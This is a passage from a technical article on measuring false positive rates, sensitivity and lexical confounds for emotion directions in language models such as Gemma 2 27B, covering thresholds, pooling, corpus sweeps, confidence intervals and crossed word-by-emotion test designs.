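The cleaning dialogues are a poor source for the threshold because cleaning removes the components along which they vary most. New neutral text may vary more, so a threshold set on the cleaning dialogues could be too low for it. The neutral corpus also has to be fairly large to estimate the rate precisely. If 5 of 500 neutral dialogues exceed the threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.3% to 2.3%.

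Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, show that this kind of separation is practical. They built directions for eight emotions from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with emotion labels, and cleaned them using 12,810 neutral comments from the same set. They first removed any neutral comment that also appeared in the texts used to build or check the directions. When they used the readings to predict whether a text was positive or negative, they fitted the scaling on training data alone and did not use the test labels to set a threshold. They don't report how often the directions activate on neutral comments, though the neutral comments left out of the cleaning would be well suited to measuring this.

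### How far emotional stories stand out

Once the threshold is fixed, sensitivity depends on how far a direction's readings on emotional text lie above its readings on ordinary text. For all 171 directions in Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell measured the gap between a direction's reading on its own stories and its readings on natural text, in standard deviations of the natural-text readings. The smallest gap was 1.01, the median was 2.08 and the largest was 3.86, for "playful". The next largest gaps were for "lazy", "amused" and "sleepy". The gaps for "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt" were below 1.2.

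Hollowell concludes that every direction carries signal above the noise of ordinary text. That is a statement about averages, and it is compatible with a high error rate. Suppose that the readings on both kinds of text follow normal curves with the same spread, and that the gap is $d$ standard deviations. At a false positive rate of $\alpha$, sensitivity is then

$$\Phi(d - z_{1-\alpha})$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given value, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the threshold, 2.33 for a rate of 1%.

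| Direction | Gap | Sensitivity at a 10% false positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.01 | 39% | 9% | 2% |
| Median | 2.08 | 79% | 40% | 16% |
| "Playful" | 3.86 | 99.5% | 94% | 78% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the median direction misses 60% of the text that expresses its emotion. If 2% of the units of text express the emotion, the median direction's precision is about 45% and the weakest direction's is 16%.

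These conversions are rough, and the errors go both ways. Hollowell built the directions from these same stories, so new emotional text would probably stand out less. But natural text contains some real emotion. Hollowell suggests that "troubled" and similar directions have small gaps because generic distress is common in ordinary writing. If so, their gap from text without distress is larger.

What the table describes also depends on what Hollowell averaged, which the paper doesn't specify. The sweep of natural text produced one projection per token, so the spread is most likely between tokens, and the table probably describes single tokens. The story reading is most likely an average over many tokens, because the extraction also averaged over each story, as Hollowell confirms in *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, the notes released with the directions. If the spread is instead between whole documents,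 the table describes documents, and single tokens would do worse.

Some studies avoid thresholds by reporting the AUC, the probability that a random text with the emotion gets a higher reading than a random text without it. Khan and colleagues used it to choose which layer to take readings from, and it suits that purpose. But it averages over all false positive rates, including ones too high to be useful. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg's pain direction separated painful sentences from matched controls with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00 in every model. Under the same normal curves, an AUC of 0.87 corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, and the direction would detect only 23% of painful sentences at a false positive rate of 1%.

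### Tokens, passages and documents

A threshold that rarely goes wrong on single tokens can go wrong on a large share of documents. Suppose that a document counts as fearful if any of its tokens is above the threshold. With a false positive rate of $p$ per token and $n$ independent tokens, the rate per document is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 0.1% of tokens activate the direction, independently of one another, a 500-token document has a 39% chance of containing at least one activation. Documents in Hollowell's corpus average about 530 tokens, so 500 is a realistic length. For only 1% of documents to contain an activation, the token rate would have to be about 0.002%, or one token in 50,000.

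Real tokens are not independent, because attention tends to give neighboring tokens similar readings. Hollowell found that whole spans of text activate together. Suppose 1,000 non-emotional documents have 500 tokens each. A token rate of 0.1% gives 500 false positives, which would fall in about 394 documents if they were scattered at random. If they came in runs of five, the 100 runs would fall in about 95 documents. The table shows how much clustering changes the document rate at a token rate of 0.1%.

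| Length of document | Independent tokens | Runs of five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 10% | 2% |
| 500 tokens | 39% | 10% |
| 2,000 tokens | 86% | 33% |

The token rate alone barely constrains the document rate, so researchers who want to make claims about documents have to count the documents that contain a false positive. In 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, a token rate of 0.1% means 500 false positives. The document rate is then 0.1% if they all fall in one document, or 50% if each falls in a different one.

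The table also shows that, under this rule, emotion directions activate on long documents more often than on short ones, regardless of topic. A difference between patents and recipes could therefore be due entirely to length. Cutting all texts into passages of equal length, such as 100 tokens, avoids this problem.

Checking many emotions at once raises the chance that a token is wrongly flagged for at least one of them. If 171 independent directions each exceeded the threshold on 0.1% of tokens, about 16% of tokens would exceed it for at least one emotion. The true share is lower because many directions are near-duplicates. In Gemma 2 27B, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, so they mostly activate together.

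Averaging is the main alternative to the any-token rule. Khan and colleagues average the activations over the whole text and project the result, which gives the same number as averaging the token projections. Sofroniew and colleagues rank transcripts by the average over Claude's own tokens. A single stray token then has little effect, and the readings on neutral text spread less. If the readings of two tokens in the same passage have a correlation of $\rho$, and single tokens have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $n$ tokens has a standard deviation of

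$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With 100 tokens and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between them, the standard deviation of the passage average is 0.46σ. A gap of 2.08 standard deviations between single tokens becomes about 4.6 between passages, and sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate rises from 40% to about 99%. The missing detail about Hollowell's averaging therefore matters a great deal.

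The gain from averaging depends on the emotion lasting for the whole passage, as it does in the stories. If a 20-token sentence expressing fear raises the reading on its tokens by two standard deviations, the average over a 500-token document rises by only 0.08 standard deviations. Averaging over a whole document is suitable for measuring its tone, but shorter passages are better for finding a brief expression of fear in a long report.

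### What to state with a rate

A reader needs the following details to interpret a false positive rate or compare it with another. The entries on the right are invented.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Direction and layer | "Afraid", cleaned, layer 31 of 46 |
| Reading | Projection, as a z-score |
| Reference text | 5,000 neutral passages, none of them in the cleaning or test sets |
| Threshold | 99th percentile of the reference text |
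| Unit and pooling | 100-token passages, average over tokens |
| False positive rate | 62 of 2,000 accident-report passages, or 3.1% (95% interval 2.4% to 4.0%) |
| Sensitivity at the same threshold | 312 of 400 fearful passages, or 78% |
| When each rule was fixed | Before the test, with no later changes |

The interval in the example assumes one passage per accident report. Passages from the same report resemble each other, so 2,000 passages from 50 reports would carry much less information than 2,000 passages from separate reports. In that case, the interval should come from resampling whole reports.

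The last row is the easiest to leave out, but the 12 prompts show why it should be included. Hollowell's later study, of six Gemma 2 models, has a good format for it. The study labels each analysis "registered" if the measure, the predicted direction and the minimum effect size were fixed before any of the data existed, "pre-stated" if the plan came later but before the analysis ran, and "unregistered" otherwise. It also lists the rules that Hollowell settled only after extracting the directions and seeing each model's values. Thresholds should be reported the same way, because anyone who can see the test readings can move the threshold until the false positive rate looks acceptable.

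## Sweeping a large corpus and reading what comes up

With a threshold and a unit of text fixed, the next step is to run the direction over a large collection of ordinary documents. A test set contains only the confusions that somebody thought of in advance. Nobody would have put a combustion engine patent into a test set for "desperate", and it came to light only because Hollowell swept a corpus. The procedure has five steps:

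1. Assemble documents that differ from the texts behind the direction. Hollowell took 47,274 documents from the four public sources that Sofroniew and colleagues had used: Common Corpus, the Pile, and two collections of conversations with AI assistants, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Isotonic. The script that built the corpus rejected exact duplicates and anything that overlapped with the emotional stories.
2. Run the model over every document and save the reading at every token, along with the length of the activation. For 171 directions and 25.1 million tokens this makes 4.3 billion readings, or about 9 gigabytes at two bytes each.
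3. Count the units of text above the threshold.
4. Read the passages with the highest readings.
5. Draw a random sample from everything above the threshold, and label it.

Hollowell's sweep saved the reading at every token for the 723 documents at the top of the lists, but only summary statistics for the rest. The released histograms are enough for step 3, but step 5 would require rerunning the sweep.

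### Why the top passages cannot give a rate

If 25,100 of the 25.1 million tokens (0.1%) exceed the threshold for "afraid", a list of the top 20 covers less than a thousandth of them. All 20 might fall on text that expresses fear while most of the other 25,080 don't, or the other way round.

A random sample of 200 from the 25,100 would give an estimate. If 50 of the 200 fall on text that expresses fear, precision is about 25%, and about 18,800 of the tokens above the threshold are false positives. To turn this into a false positive rate, let $q$ be the share of all tokens above the threshold, $P$ the precision, and $\pi$ the share of tokens that belong to fearful text. Then

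$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{q\,(1-P)}{1-\pi}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{q\,P}{\pi}$$

$\pi$ is usually unknown, but it hardly affects the false positive rate when fear is rare. If $\pi$ is 2% rather than 0.2%, the false positive rate rises only from 0.075% to 0.077%, but sensitivity falls from 12.5% to 1.3%. A sweep therefore measures false positives well but sensitivity poorly, unless someone also labels a large sample from below the threshold.

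A list of top passages can also persuade readers that a direction means something when it doesn't. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an older language model from Google. They represented each of 624,712 sentences as a vector and ranked the sentences by single coordinates, or neurons. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what a song meant. In a Wikipedia dataset, they were about events on a particular date, and in a collection of novels, they were about characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

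Two annotators then looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| Top of the ranking for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 66% to 91% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 5% to 31% |

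The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the original paper gives no intervals, so the ones here come from the Wilson formula below. Even with these small samples, the top sentences for a random direction clearly looked more meaningful than randomly drawn sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the model placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences at the far end of any direction resemble each other.

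An emotion direction has some protection against this that an emotion feature named from its top passages lacks, because the direction is named first and readers look for one particular theme. The study also shows the risk of relying on a single reader. In another 38% of the random sets, one annotator saw a pattern and the other didn't, so on average an annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets.

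### Intervals, including the case of no false positives

The textbook interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, works badly near zero, which is where a good false positive rate should be. If a sample contains no false positives, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 0%, "implying certainty simply because no events were observed", as *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) puts it. The Wilson interval avoids this. For $k$ false positives in $n$ samples, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

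$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

The same formula works for precision. For the 50 correct readings out of 200, it gives 20% to 31%.

When none of $N$ neutral samples exceeds the threshold, there is a simple bound. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false positives is $(1-p)^N$. This chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

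So the upper 95% limit on the rate is about $3/N$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients.

If a direction stays below its threshold on all of 500 neutral passages, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. In the earlier example where 2% of passages express fear, an "afraid" direction needed a false positive rate of about 0.18% to reach 90% precision. Showing that its rate is that low would take about 1,700 neutral passages with no false positives.

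The difference between a false positive rate of zero and one just above zero matters most when the target is rare. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 cases, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Every positive result is correct if the false positive rate is zero, but precision drops to 4.9% if the rate is 1 in 13,000. At 3 in 13,000, the upper bound given by the rule of three, precision would be about 1.7%.

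All these formulas assume independent samples, but tokens from the same document are not independent. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), language models played games, and many trials shared a prompt. Resampling whole groups of related trials, instead of treating each trial as independent, widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

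Researchers can compute a valid Wilson interval for a sweep's precision in the corpus from a random sample of the tokens above the threshold. To make a claim about new documents, they need to compute the interval by resampling whole documents, because one unusual document may contain many of those tokens.

### Where the emotion directions peak in Gemma 2 27B

While choosing passages to print in a figure, Hollowell noticed that most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" contained no relevant emotion. The high readings were on contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't", and on citation and figure markers. The engine patent appeared for both emotions. Hollowell then found the token in the corpus with the highest reading for each of the 171 directions, and sorted these tokens by a fixed rule that ignores their context.

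| Peak token | Directions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bare numeral | 36 | 21.1% |
| Punctuation or symbol | 23 | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 20 | 11.7% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 11 | 6.4% |
| Anything else | 81 | 47.4% |

For 90 of the 171 directions (52.6%), the single highest-activating token is a numeral, punctuation, whitespace or a function word. Across the top 20 passages for every direction, 48.4% of the peaks fall on these kinds of token. Hollowell treats the figures as a minimum for how often the peak token is misleading, because the rule does not assess content words such as "pounding", which might refer to a heart or a hammer.

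Many of the passages behind the 52.6% do express the emotion, and only the location of the peak is odd, so the figure is not a false positive rate. All 36 numerals are digits from the LMSYS conversations, where placeholders such as "NAME_1" replace people's names. In a sentence like "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the reading is high across the whole emotional span and highest on the digit. For "overjoyed" and similar emotions, this reading is correct for the passage as a whole. The reading on the engine patent is wrong for both the passage and the token.

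Hollowell judges that the top passages fit their emotions overall, despite those for "desperate" and "surprised", but does not give a count, so the off-target rate is unknown even for passages at the top of the lists. Labeling the 3,420 top passages would give that rate, and step 5 would extend the measurement to every passage above a threshold.

The 36 directions that peak on these digits include many forms of high-energy joy, as well as "embarrassed", "humiliated", "outraged" and gratitude. Hollowell observes that these emotions all concern how a person relates or appears to others, so passages about them are likely to name people.

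#### The comparison with random directions

Hollowell ran 200 random directions through the same steps to see whether such peaks are specific to emotion directions. The random directions peaked on numerals, punctuation, whitespace or function words 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion directions in this comparison. Hollowell concludes that these peaks are partly a general property of extreme readings on this corpus, and that emotion directions peak on content words well above chance.

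The random directions clearly support the claim about extreme readings. The claim that emotion directions do better is less certain, because it depends on how many of the 171 directions are independent. If all of them are, the gap of 14.5 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 24 points. But many are near-duplicates, and if the full set carries no more information than 57 independent directions, the interval includes zero.

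Hollowell's own results show how much the directions overlap at the top:

- **Joy.** Eight of the ten directions in this family have exactly the same peak, a placeholder digit in a single LMSYS conversation.
- **Fear.** The top-20 lists of sixteen directions have 320 places between them, and only 72 different peaks fill these places. "Frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20 top passages. Hollowell describes the family at this extreme as "a single racing-heart detector".

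An anomaly in one document can therefore appear as the top result for many emotions at once. Hollowell warns that individual peaks would probably change with a different corpus, but thinks the rates across all directions would carry over, as would the tendency of fear-related directions to peak on the same bodily signs. The rates still depend somewhat on the mix of documents, because without the LMSYS placeholders the 36 numeral peaks would fall elsewhere.

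Comparing the peaks with the corpus itself would also help. Function words and punctuation probably make up around half of ordinary English text. Function words account for just 6.4% of the peaks, far below their usual share of text, while numerals almost certainly make up a far larger share of the peaks than of the text. The combined figure of 52.6% doesn't show this difference.

#### When the emotion word is in the document

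Hollowell also checked how often a document's highest reading falls on the word for its emotion. Of the 3,420 documents in the top-20 lists, 148 contain that word, and the highest reading falls on it in 9 of them (6.1%, Wilson interval 3.2% to 11.2%).

This confirms that the peak is a poor guide to where the emotion is, but it does not mean that the directions are insensitive to emotion words. The 723 stored documents average about 1,150 tokens. If the emotion word occurs once, a randomly placed peak would land on it less than 0.1% of the time, so 6.1% is many times the chance rate. Some of the 148 matches may not refer to an emotion, since the list of 171 words includes "content", "kind" and "patient". The stories used to build the directions never contained the emotion word, so there was little reason to expect it to have the highest reading.

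The 723 documents are also about twice as long as the corpus average, which is expected because ranking documents by their highest token activation favors longer ones.

These findings don't undermine Hollowell's result that all 171 directions have higher readings on their own stories than on ordinary text. Hollowell concludes that the directions activate on emotional passages, but often in the wrong part of the passage. The top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests.

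### Two explanations for peaks on punctuation and names

The peaks could be artifacts, since raw projections favor tokens with long activations. For an activation $x$ and a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, the typical size of the projection is

$$\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A token whose activation is twice as long will typically have a reading twice as large, whatever the direction represents. If stray whitespace or digits in placeholders have unusually long activations, they will appear at the top of many lists. The high rate for random directions fits this explanation. Testing it would require another run that saves the activation lengths.

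Alternatively, the model may store emotional information at these positions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this for sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. The GPT-2 and Pythia models they studied store sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas, periods and names, and later parts of the models use it. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif.

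Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and had it predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous" about an invitation. They then swapped in activations from a version with the opposite preference, keeping the attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't shift its attention to other parts of the story. Swapping the whole phrase, such as "John hates parties," including its comma, reduced the difference between the model's scores for the two answers by 75%. Swapping only the words reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas by 37%.

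The periods mattered more, relative to the phrases, when the question came later. When the question followed soon after the phrases, changing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text inserted after each phrase, it had 1.15 times the effect.

The effect also appeared in real movie reviews. On a set of reviews that Pythia 2.8B had classified perfectly, removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy to 62%. Removing it only from the commas reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half as much. Removing random directions from every token had almost no effect.

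Later studies suggest that models vary in how much they rely on such tokens. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that deleting articles, commas and other minor tokens consistently lowered performance on a general knowledge test and a long-text test, even when they deleted only irrelevant ones. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested three models on logic questions. At each layer, they set the activations of periods and question marks to zero, and in a separate test set all other activations to zero. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for answering correctly in five of twelve layers. In a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but never both necessary and sufficient.

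The Gemma result is some evidence against summarization in Hollowell's model, which is also a Gemma. But it comes from a much smaller model that Chauhan and colleagues had fine-tuned on logic questions, and it is weak evidence about emotion. The closest evidence on emotion comes from Claude, where readings at the colon before a reply predicted the reply's emotion.

Summarization and long activation vectors probably each explain some of the peaks. Summarization doesn't explain the engine patent unless an earlier part of it conveyed emotion, which is unlikely. Vector length alone doesn't explain why the peaks for joy fall on a digit in a joyful sentence, since the same placeholders also appear in unemotional sentences in the LMSYS conversations. A digit would produce the highest reading if its activation vector were long and also carried information about a happy person.

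To separate the two, Hollowell proposes removing the emotion directions only at the structural positions and measuring whether the readings in the surrounding passage and the model's later output change. If they do, the model uses the information at those positions. As a control, researchers would need to remove the directions from the same number of content words. An easier test is to replace "NAME_1" with an ordinary name and run the passage again. If the peak moves to the new name, the digit did not cause it, but if the peak disappears, the placeholder probably did.

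Until someone runs these tests, excluding punctuation and names from the counts is risky, because it could remove correct readings along with the artifacts if the model summarizes emotion at those tokens. Averaging over short passages reduces the influence of any single token and doesn't require researchers to choose between the explanations.

### A probe that did well on dialogues and badly on documents

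Sofroniew and colleagues also used a sweep to check a different kind of instrument, and the results changed their conclusion. Their emotion directions follow the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text. The researchers wanted to know whether Claude also represents a speaker's emotional state continuously, even when the speaker is talking about something else, so they generated dialogues in which an introduction describes a character's emotion. The character then expresses it, hides it, or talks about something unrelated.

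From the activations on the character's turns, they trained a logistic regression classifier to choose among 15 emotions. In its usual form, such a classifier learns a direction $w_e$ and a constant $b_e$ for each emotion, and computes

$$P(e \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_e \cdot x + b_e)}{\sum_{e'} \exp(w_{e'} \cdot x + b_{e'})}$$

They held out 10% of the data for testing. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

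| Type of dialogue | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Character expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Character hides the emotion | 76% |
| Character discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Character writes a story | 76% |
| Character discusses other people | 83% |

These figures, especially the 39% on neutral topics, are weaker evidence for a lasting representation of emotion than they appear. When the researchers swept the classifier's directions over a large set of natural documents, the results were "notably messy". The top passages had little discernible emotional content, and the readings were very low overall. The researchers suspect the classifier had picked up idiosyncratic patterns in the training dialogues, and they declined to interpret it as detecting a lasting emotional state.

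The held-out test could not have revealed this problem. The test dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues, so a quirk of the generated text that identified the emotion in one set would also identify it in the other. If the model had the introduction in its context, the classifier could also have relied on traces of it, which ordinary documents lack. The probabilities in the formula always add up to one, so the classifier cannot output "none of these". Every test dialogue had one of the 15 emotions as its correct answer, so the test accuracy doesn't measure false positives on text with none of them.

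The sweep does not supply a false positive rate for the classifier either. Every direction has top passages, even if all its readings on natural text are close to zero. If a researcher set a threshold using the emotional dialogues, perhaps very few natural passages would exceed it. The classifier would then have a low false positive rate on ordinary text despite its messy top passages, and its main fault would be missing real emotion. To find out, someone would have to fix that threshold, count the natural passages above it, and label a random sample from above and below it.

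## Testing danger words, risk words and emotion words

A sweep might find several annual reports among the top passages for "afraid". The word "risk" is an obvious possible cause, since it appears on nearly every page of such reports. But a sweep can't show that the word is responsible, because annual reports also differ from other documents in subject, tone and layout, any of which could raise the reading. "Risk" is a lexical trigger if it raises the reading whether or not the text conveys fear. To test that, researchers have to change the word and keep the rest of the passage the same.

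### Crossing the word with the emotion

A crossed design varies two things independently, here whether a passage expresses fear and whether it contains the suspected word. The passages and readings below are invented. Each reading is a z-score averaged over many passages of the same kind.

| | Ordinary word | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| **No fear** | "The fund's inflation-adjusted return was 6%." Reading: 0.0 | "The fund's risk-adjusted return was 6%." Reading: 0.6 |
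| **Fear** | "Someone was forcing the back door. She lay shaking under the bed and could not make a sound." Reading: 2.4 | "Someone was forcing the back door. She lay shaking under the bed and could not risk a sound." Reading: 2.6 |

Let $r_{ew}$ be the average reading in a cell, where $e$ is 1 if the passage expresses fear and $w$ is 1 if it contains the trigger word. Three numbers then describe the table:

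$$\text{word effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{01} - r_{00}) + (r_{11} - r_{10})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.4$$

$$\text{emotion effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{10} - r_{00}) + (r_{11} - r_{01})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(2.4 + 2.0) = 2.2$$

$$\text{interaction} = (r_{11} - r_{10}) - (r_{01} - r_{00}) = 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$$

Fear in the passage raises the reading more than five times as much as the word does. The interaction is negative, so the word adds less when the passage already expresses fear.

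The relevant word effect for false positives is the 0.6 in the top row, because the average of 0.4 also includes fearful passages. If readings on non-fearful passages follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold gives a 1% false positive rate when the trigger word is absent, then moving the whole curve up by 0.6 raises the rate to 4.2%. A word effect that looks small next to the emotion effect can therefore quadruple the false positives in documents that use the word often.

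The ordinary word keeps the two versions alike in length and grammar. If researchers compared "risk-adjusted return" with plain "return", they would be measuring the effect of a longer phrase as well. The trigger word should also appear in a use that involves no danger, since otherwise the passage belongs under the "threat only" label and the test no longer isolates the word. Such uses are easy to find:

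| Direction | With the trigger word | With an ordinary word |
|---|---|---|
| "Afraid" | "The hazard ratio was 1.2." | "The odds ratio was 1.2." |
| "Afraid" | "The ferry stops at Danger Point." | "The ferry stops at Sandy Point." |
| "Afraid" | "I'm afraid the shop closes at six." | "I believe the shop closes at six." |
| "Depressed" | "There is a shallow depression in the lawn." | "There is a shallow dip in the lawn." |

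Sofroniew and colleagues calculated which words each direction makes the model more likely to write, and these are an easy source of further test words. For "desperate" they include "urgent" and "bankrupt", and for "afraid" they include "panic" and "terror". Such words don't necessarily raise the reading when they appear in the input, but "urgent" and "bankrupt" are worth testing because they are so common in unemotional business writing.

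The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect that matters. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation $s$, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% level requires about

$$n = \frac{7.84\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. With $s = 1$ and $\delta = 0.3$, this is 87. An interaction of the same size requires about twice as many pairs in each row, because it is a difference between two differences. The pairs should also use many different trigger words. A hundred sentences with "risk" give a good estimate for "risk" but say little about danger vocabulary in general.

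A search found no published study that tests emotion directions with danger or risk words. The closest is *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), which crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of a harm word and a matched neutral word. It measured a direction for refusing requests, and "fears" in the title is a metaphor. It is therefore unknown how much "risk" or "danger" raises an "afraid" reading. The published experiments on emotion cover other parts of the table.

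### Emotional passages without emotion words

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) varies the emotion in a text without using emotion words, which corresponds to the left column of the table. It contains 192 short vignettes about eight emotions, including terror, rage and grief. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote them without naming the target emotion or using close synonyms or phrases such as "lost his temper". Each vignette has a neutral version of about the same length, with the same characters, setting and objects.

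In one pair, a father has thrown papers across the floor. They show that his brother emptied the daughter's college fund in six withdrawals over nine months. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, he has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by 4%, the six transactions are automatic deposits, and he uses the phone to check the account. The two versions have 82 and 81 words.

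To check that the vignettes contain few obvious clues to their emotion, Keeman ran them through a small classifier that sorts text into seven emotion classes and was trained on Reddit comments. On average, the classifier gave the emotional versions a 44% probability of being emotional, compared with 24% for the neutral ones. But it identified the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% on a control set full of emotion words.

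The classifier's 5.2% accuracy is below the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven classes. It put much of its probability on disgust, whatever the target emotion was, and the eight target emotions don't map neatly onto its seven classes. The check shows that this classifier relies on emotion words to tell emotions apart, but a better classifier might still do so from other word choices.

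The set provides 24 terror vignettes and 192 neutral texts for testing an "afraid" direction. If the direction activates on 18 of the 24 vignettes, its sensitivity to fear without fear words is 75%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 88%. If it activates on none of the neutral texts, its false positive rate on texts like these is below about 1.6%. That rate would not apply to texts with danger words, because the neutral versions describe routine events and Keeman didn't plant trigger words in them. Trigger words would be simple to add. For example, the college fund could be a "low-risk fund" in one copy of the neutral version and a "low-cost fund" in another. Making the same change in the emotional version would complete the crossed design.

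#### Detecting emotion and naming it

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) had already tested six Llama and Gemma models on a smaller set of 96 vignettes and 96 neutral versions. Keeman trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the models' activations. A probe that separated emotional from neutral versions reached an AUC of 1.000 in essentially every model, within the first 9% to 38% of the layers.

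Naming the emotion was harder. A probe for the eight emotions reached 0.999 or 1.000 on texts that contained emotion words and 0.933 to 0.989 on the vignettes, a drop of 1.1% to 6.6%. The two smallest models, with about 1 billion parameters, had the largest drops.

The perfect score is less impressive because the probe learned from pairs that one person wrote to a single recipe. It could use any consistent difference between the halves, such as whether the scene ends unresolved. An "afraid" direction built from other texts lacks this advantage and could score much lower on the same vignettes.

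A transfer test comes closer to that situation. Probes trained on texts with emotion words reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, and probes trained on the vignettes reached 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. Keeman concludes that probes trained on texts with emotion words come to rely partly on those words. That is plausible, and it favors building directions from stories in which the emotion word is banned, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. But crowdworkers wrote one set of texts and a psychologist wrote the other, so the asymmetry may not be entirely due to emotion words.

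There is some evidence that emotion words give small models a shortcut. In the smallest instruction-tuned Llama model, Keeman switched off attention in one layer at a time. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for only one of the 16 layers on texts with emotion words, but for 12 layers on the vignettes. In the models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, switching off attention in a single layer almost never reduced accuracy that much on either kind of text.

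### Words that describe the situation

Texts with the emotion words removed still contain words for whatever caused the emotion. Keeman scored the texts with VADER, a program that looks up positive and negative words in a dictionary. None of the strongly rated words were emotion labels, but they included "wrong" ten times and "death" and "died" eight times each. VADER rated about 3% of the text in the emotional versions as negative, and about 1% in the neutral versions. A direction that responded only to "death" and "withdrawal" could therefore separate many of the pairs.

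Keeman answers that VADER's sentiment scores don't follow the target emotions, since grief vignettes score slightly positive and amazement vignettes score negative. This is a good argument against an explanation based on counting good and bad words, but a word can suggest a particular emotion without being good or bad, as "urn" suggests grief.

#### What averaged word vectors can do

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much of this kind of information remains when emotion words are excluded. He used static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near a given word. "Sharp" therefore has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, so word order and context had no effect, and built emotion directions from the averages.

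Another model wrote the 709 stories about 12 emotions, using Sofroniew and colleagues' prompt, which banned the emotion word and its synonyms. Barenholtz tested the directions on topics that were not used to build them.

| Direction built from | AUC, each emotion against the other eleven | Stories assigned to the right emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors of the stories | 0.84 to 0.88 | 41% to 51% |
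| The vector of the emotion word alone | 0.75 to 0.80 | 28% to 33% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 8% |

The second row is striking because its directions used no stories. The vector for "afraid", compared with the vectors for the other emotion names, is already close to the words people use around fear. On Reddit comments with emotion labels, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about one point.

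Banning emotion words from the stories used to build a direction, or from the test vignettes, therefore doesn't rule out that the direction responds to vocabulary. Barenholtz did not test Keeman's vignettes, where the task would be harder because the two versions of a scene share most of their objects and characters. Testing averaged word vectors on those pairs would show how much of the difference is lexical, without requiring access to a language model.

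The same study weakens one of the better arguments that the pain direction tracks more than wording. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg's pain direction gave low scores to sentences that describe an injury without pain, which suggested that it tracked the pain rather than the injury. But averaged word vectors also give these sentences much lower scores than the pain sentences, so the difference in wording is evidently enough to produce the result. Language models did better at separating pain from intense positive experiences. Their pain directions did so in every model, while averaged word vectors did so only weakly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71.

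#### Directions built before the first layer

Hollowell ran a similar check inside Gemma 2 27B. Before its first layer, the model looks up a fixed vector for each token that doesn't depend on context. Hollowell averaged these vectors over the same 205,200 stories, built 171 emotion directions from them in the usual way, and compared them with those from layer 31.

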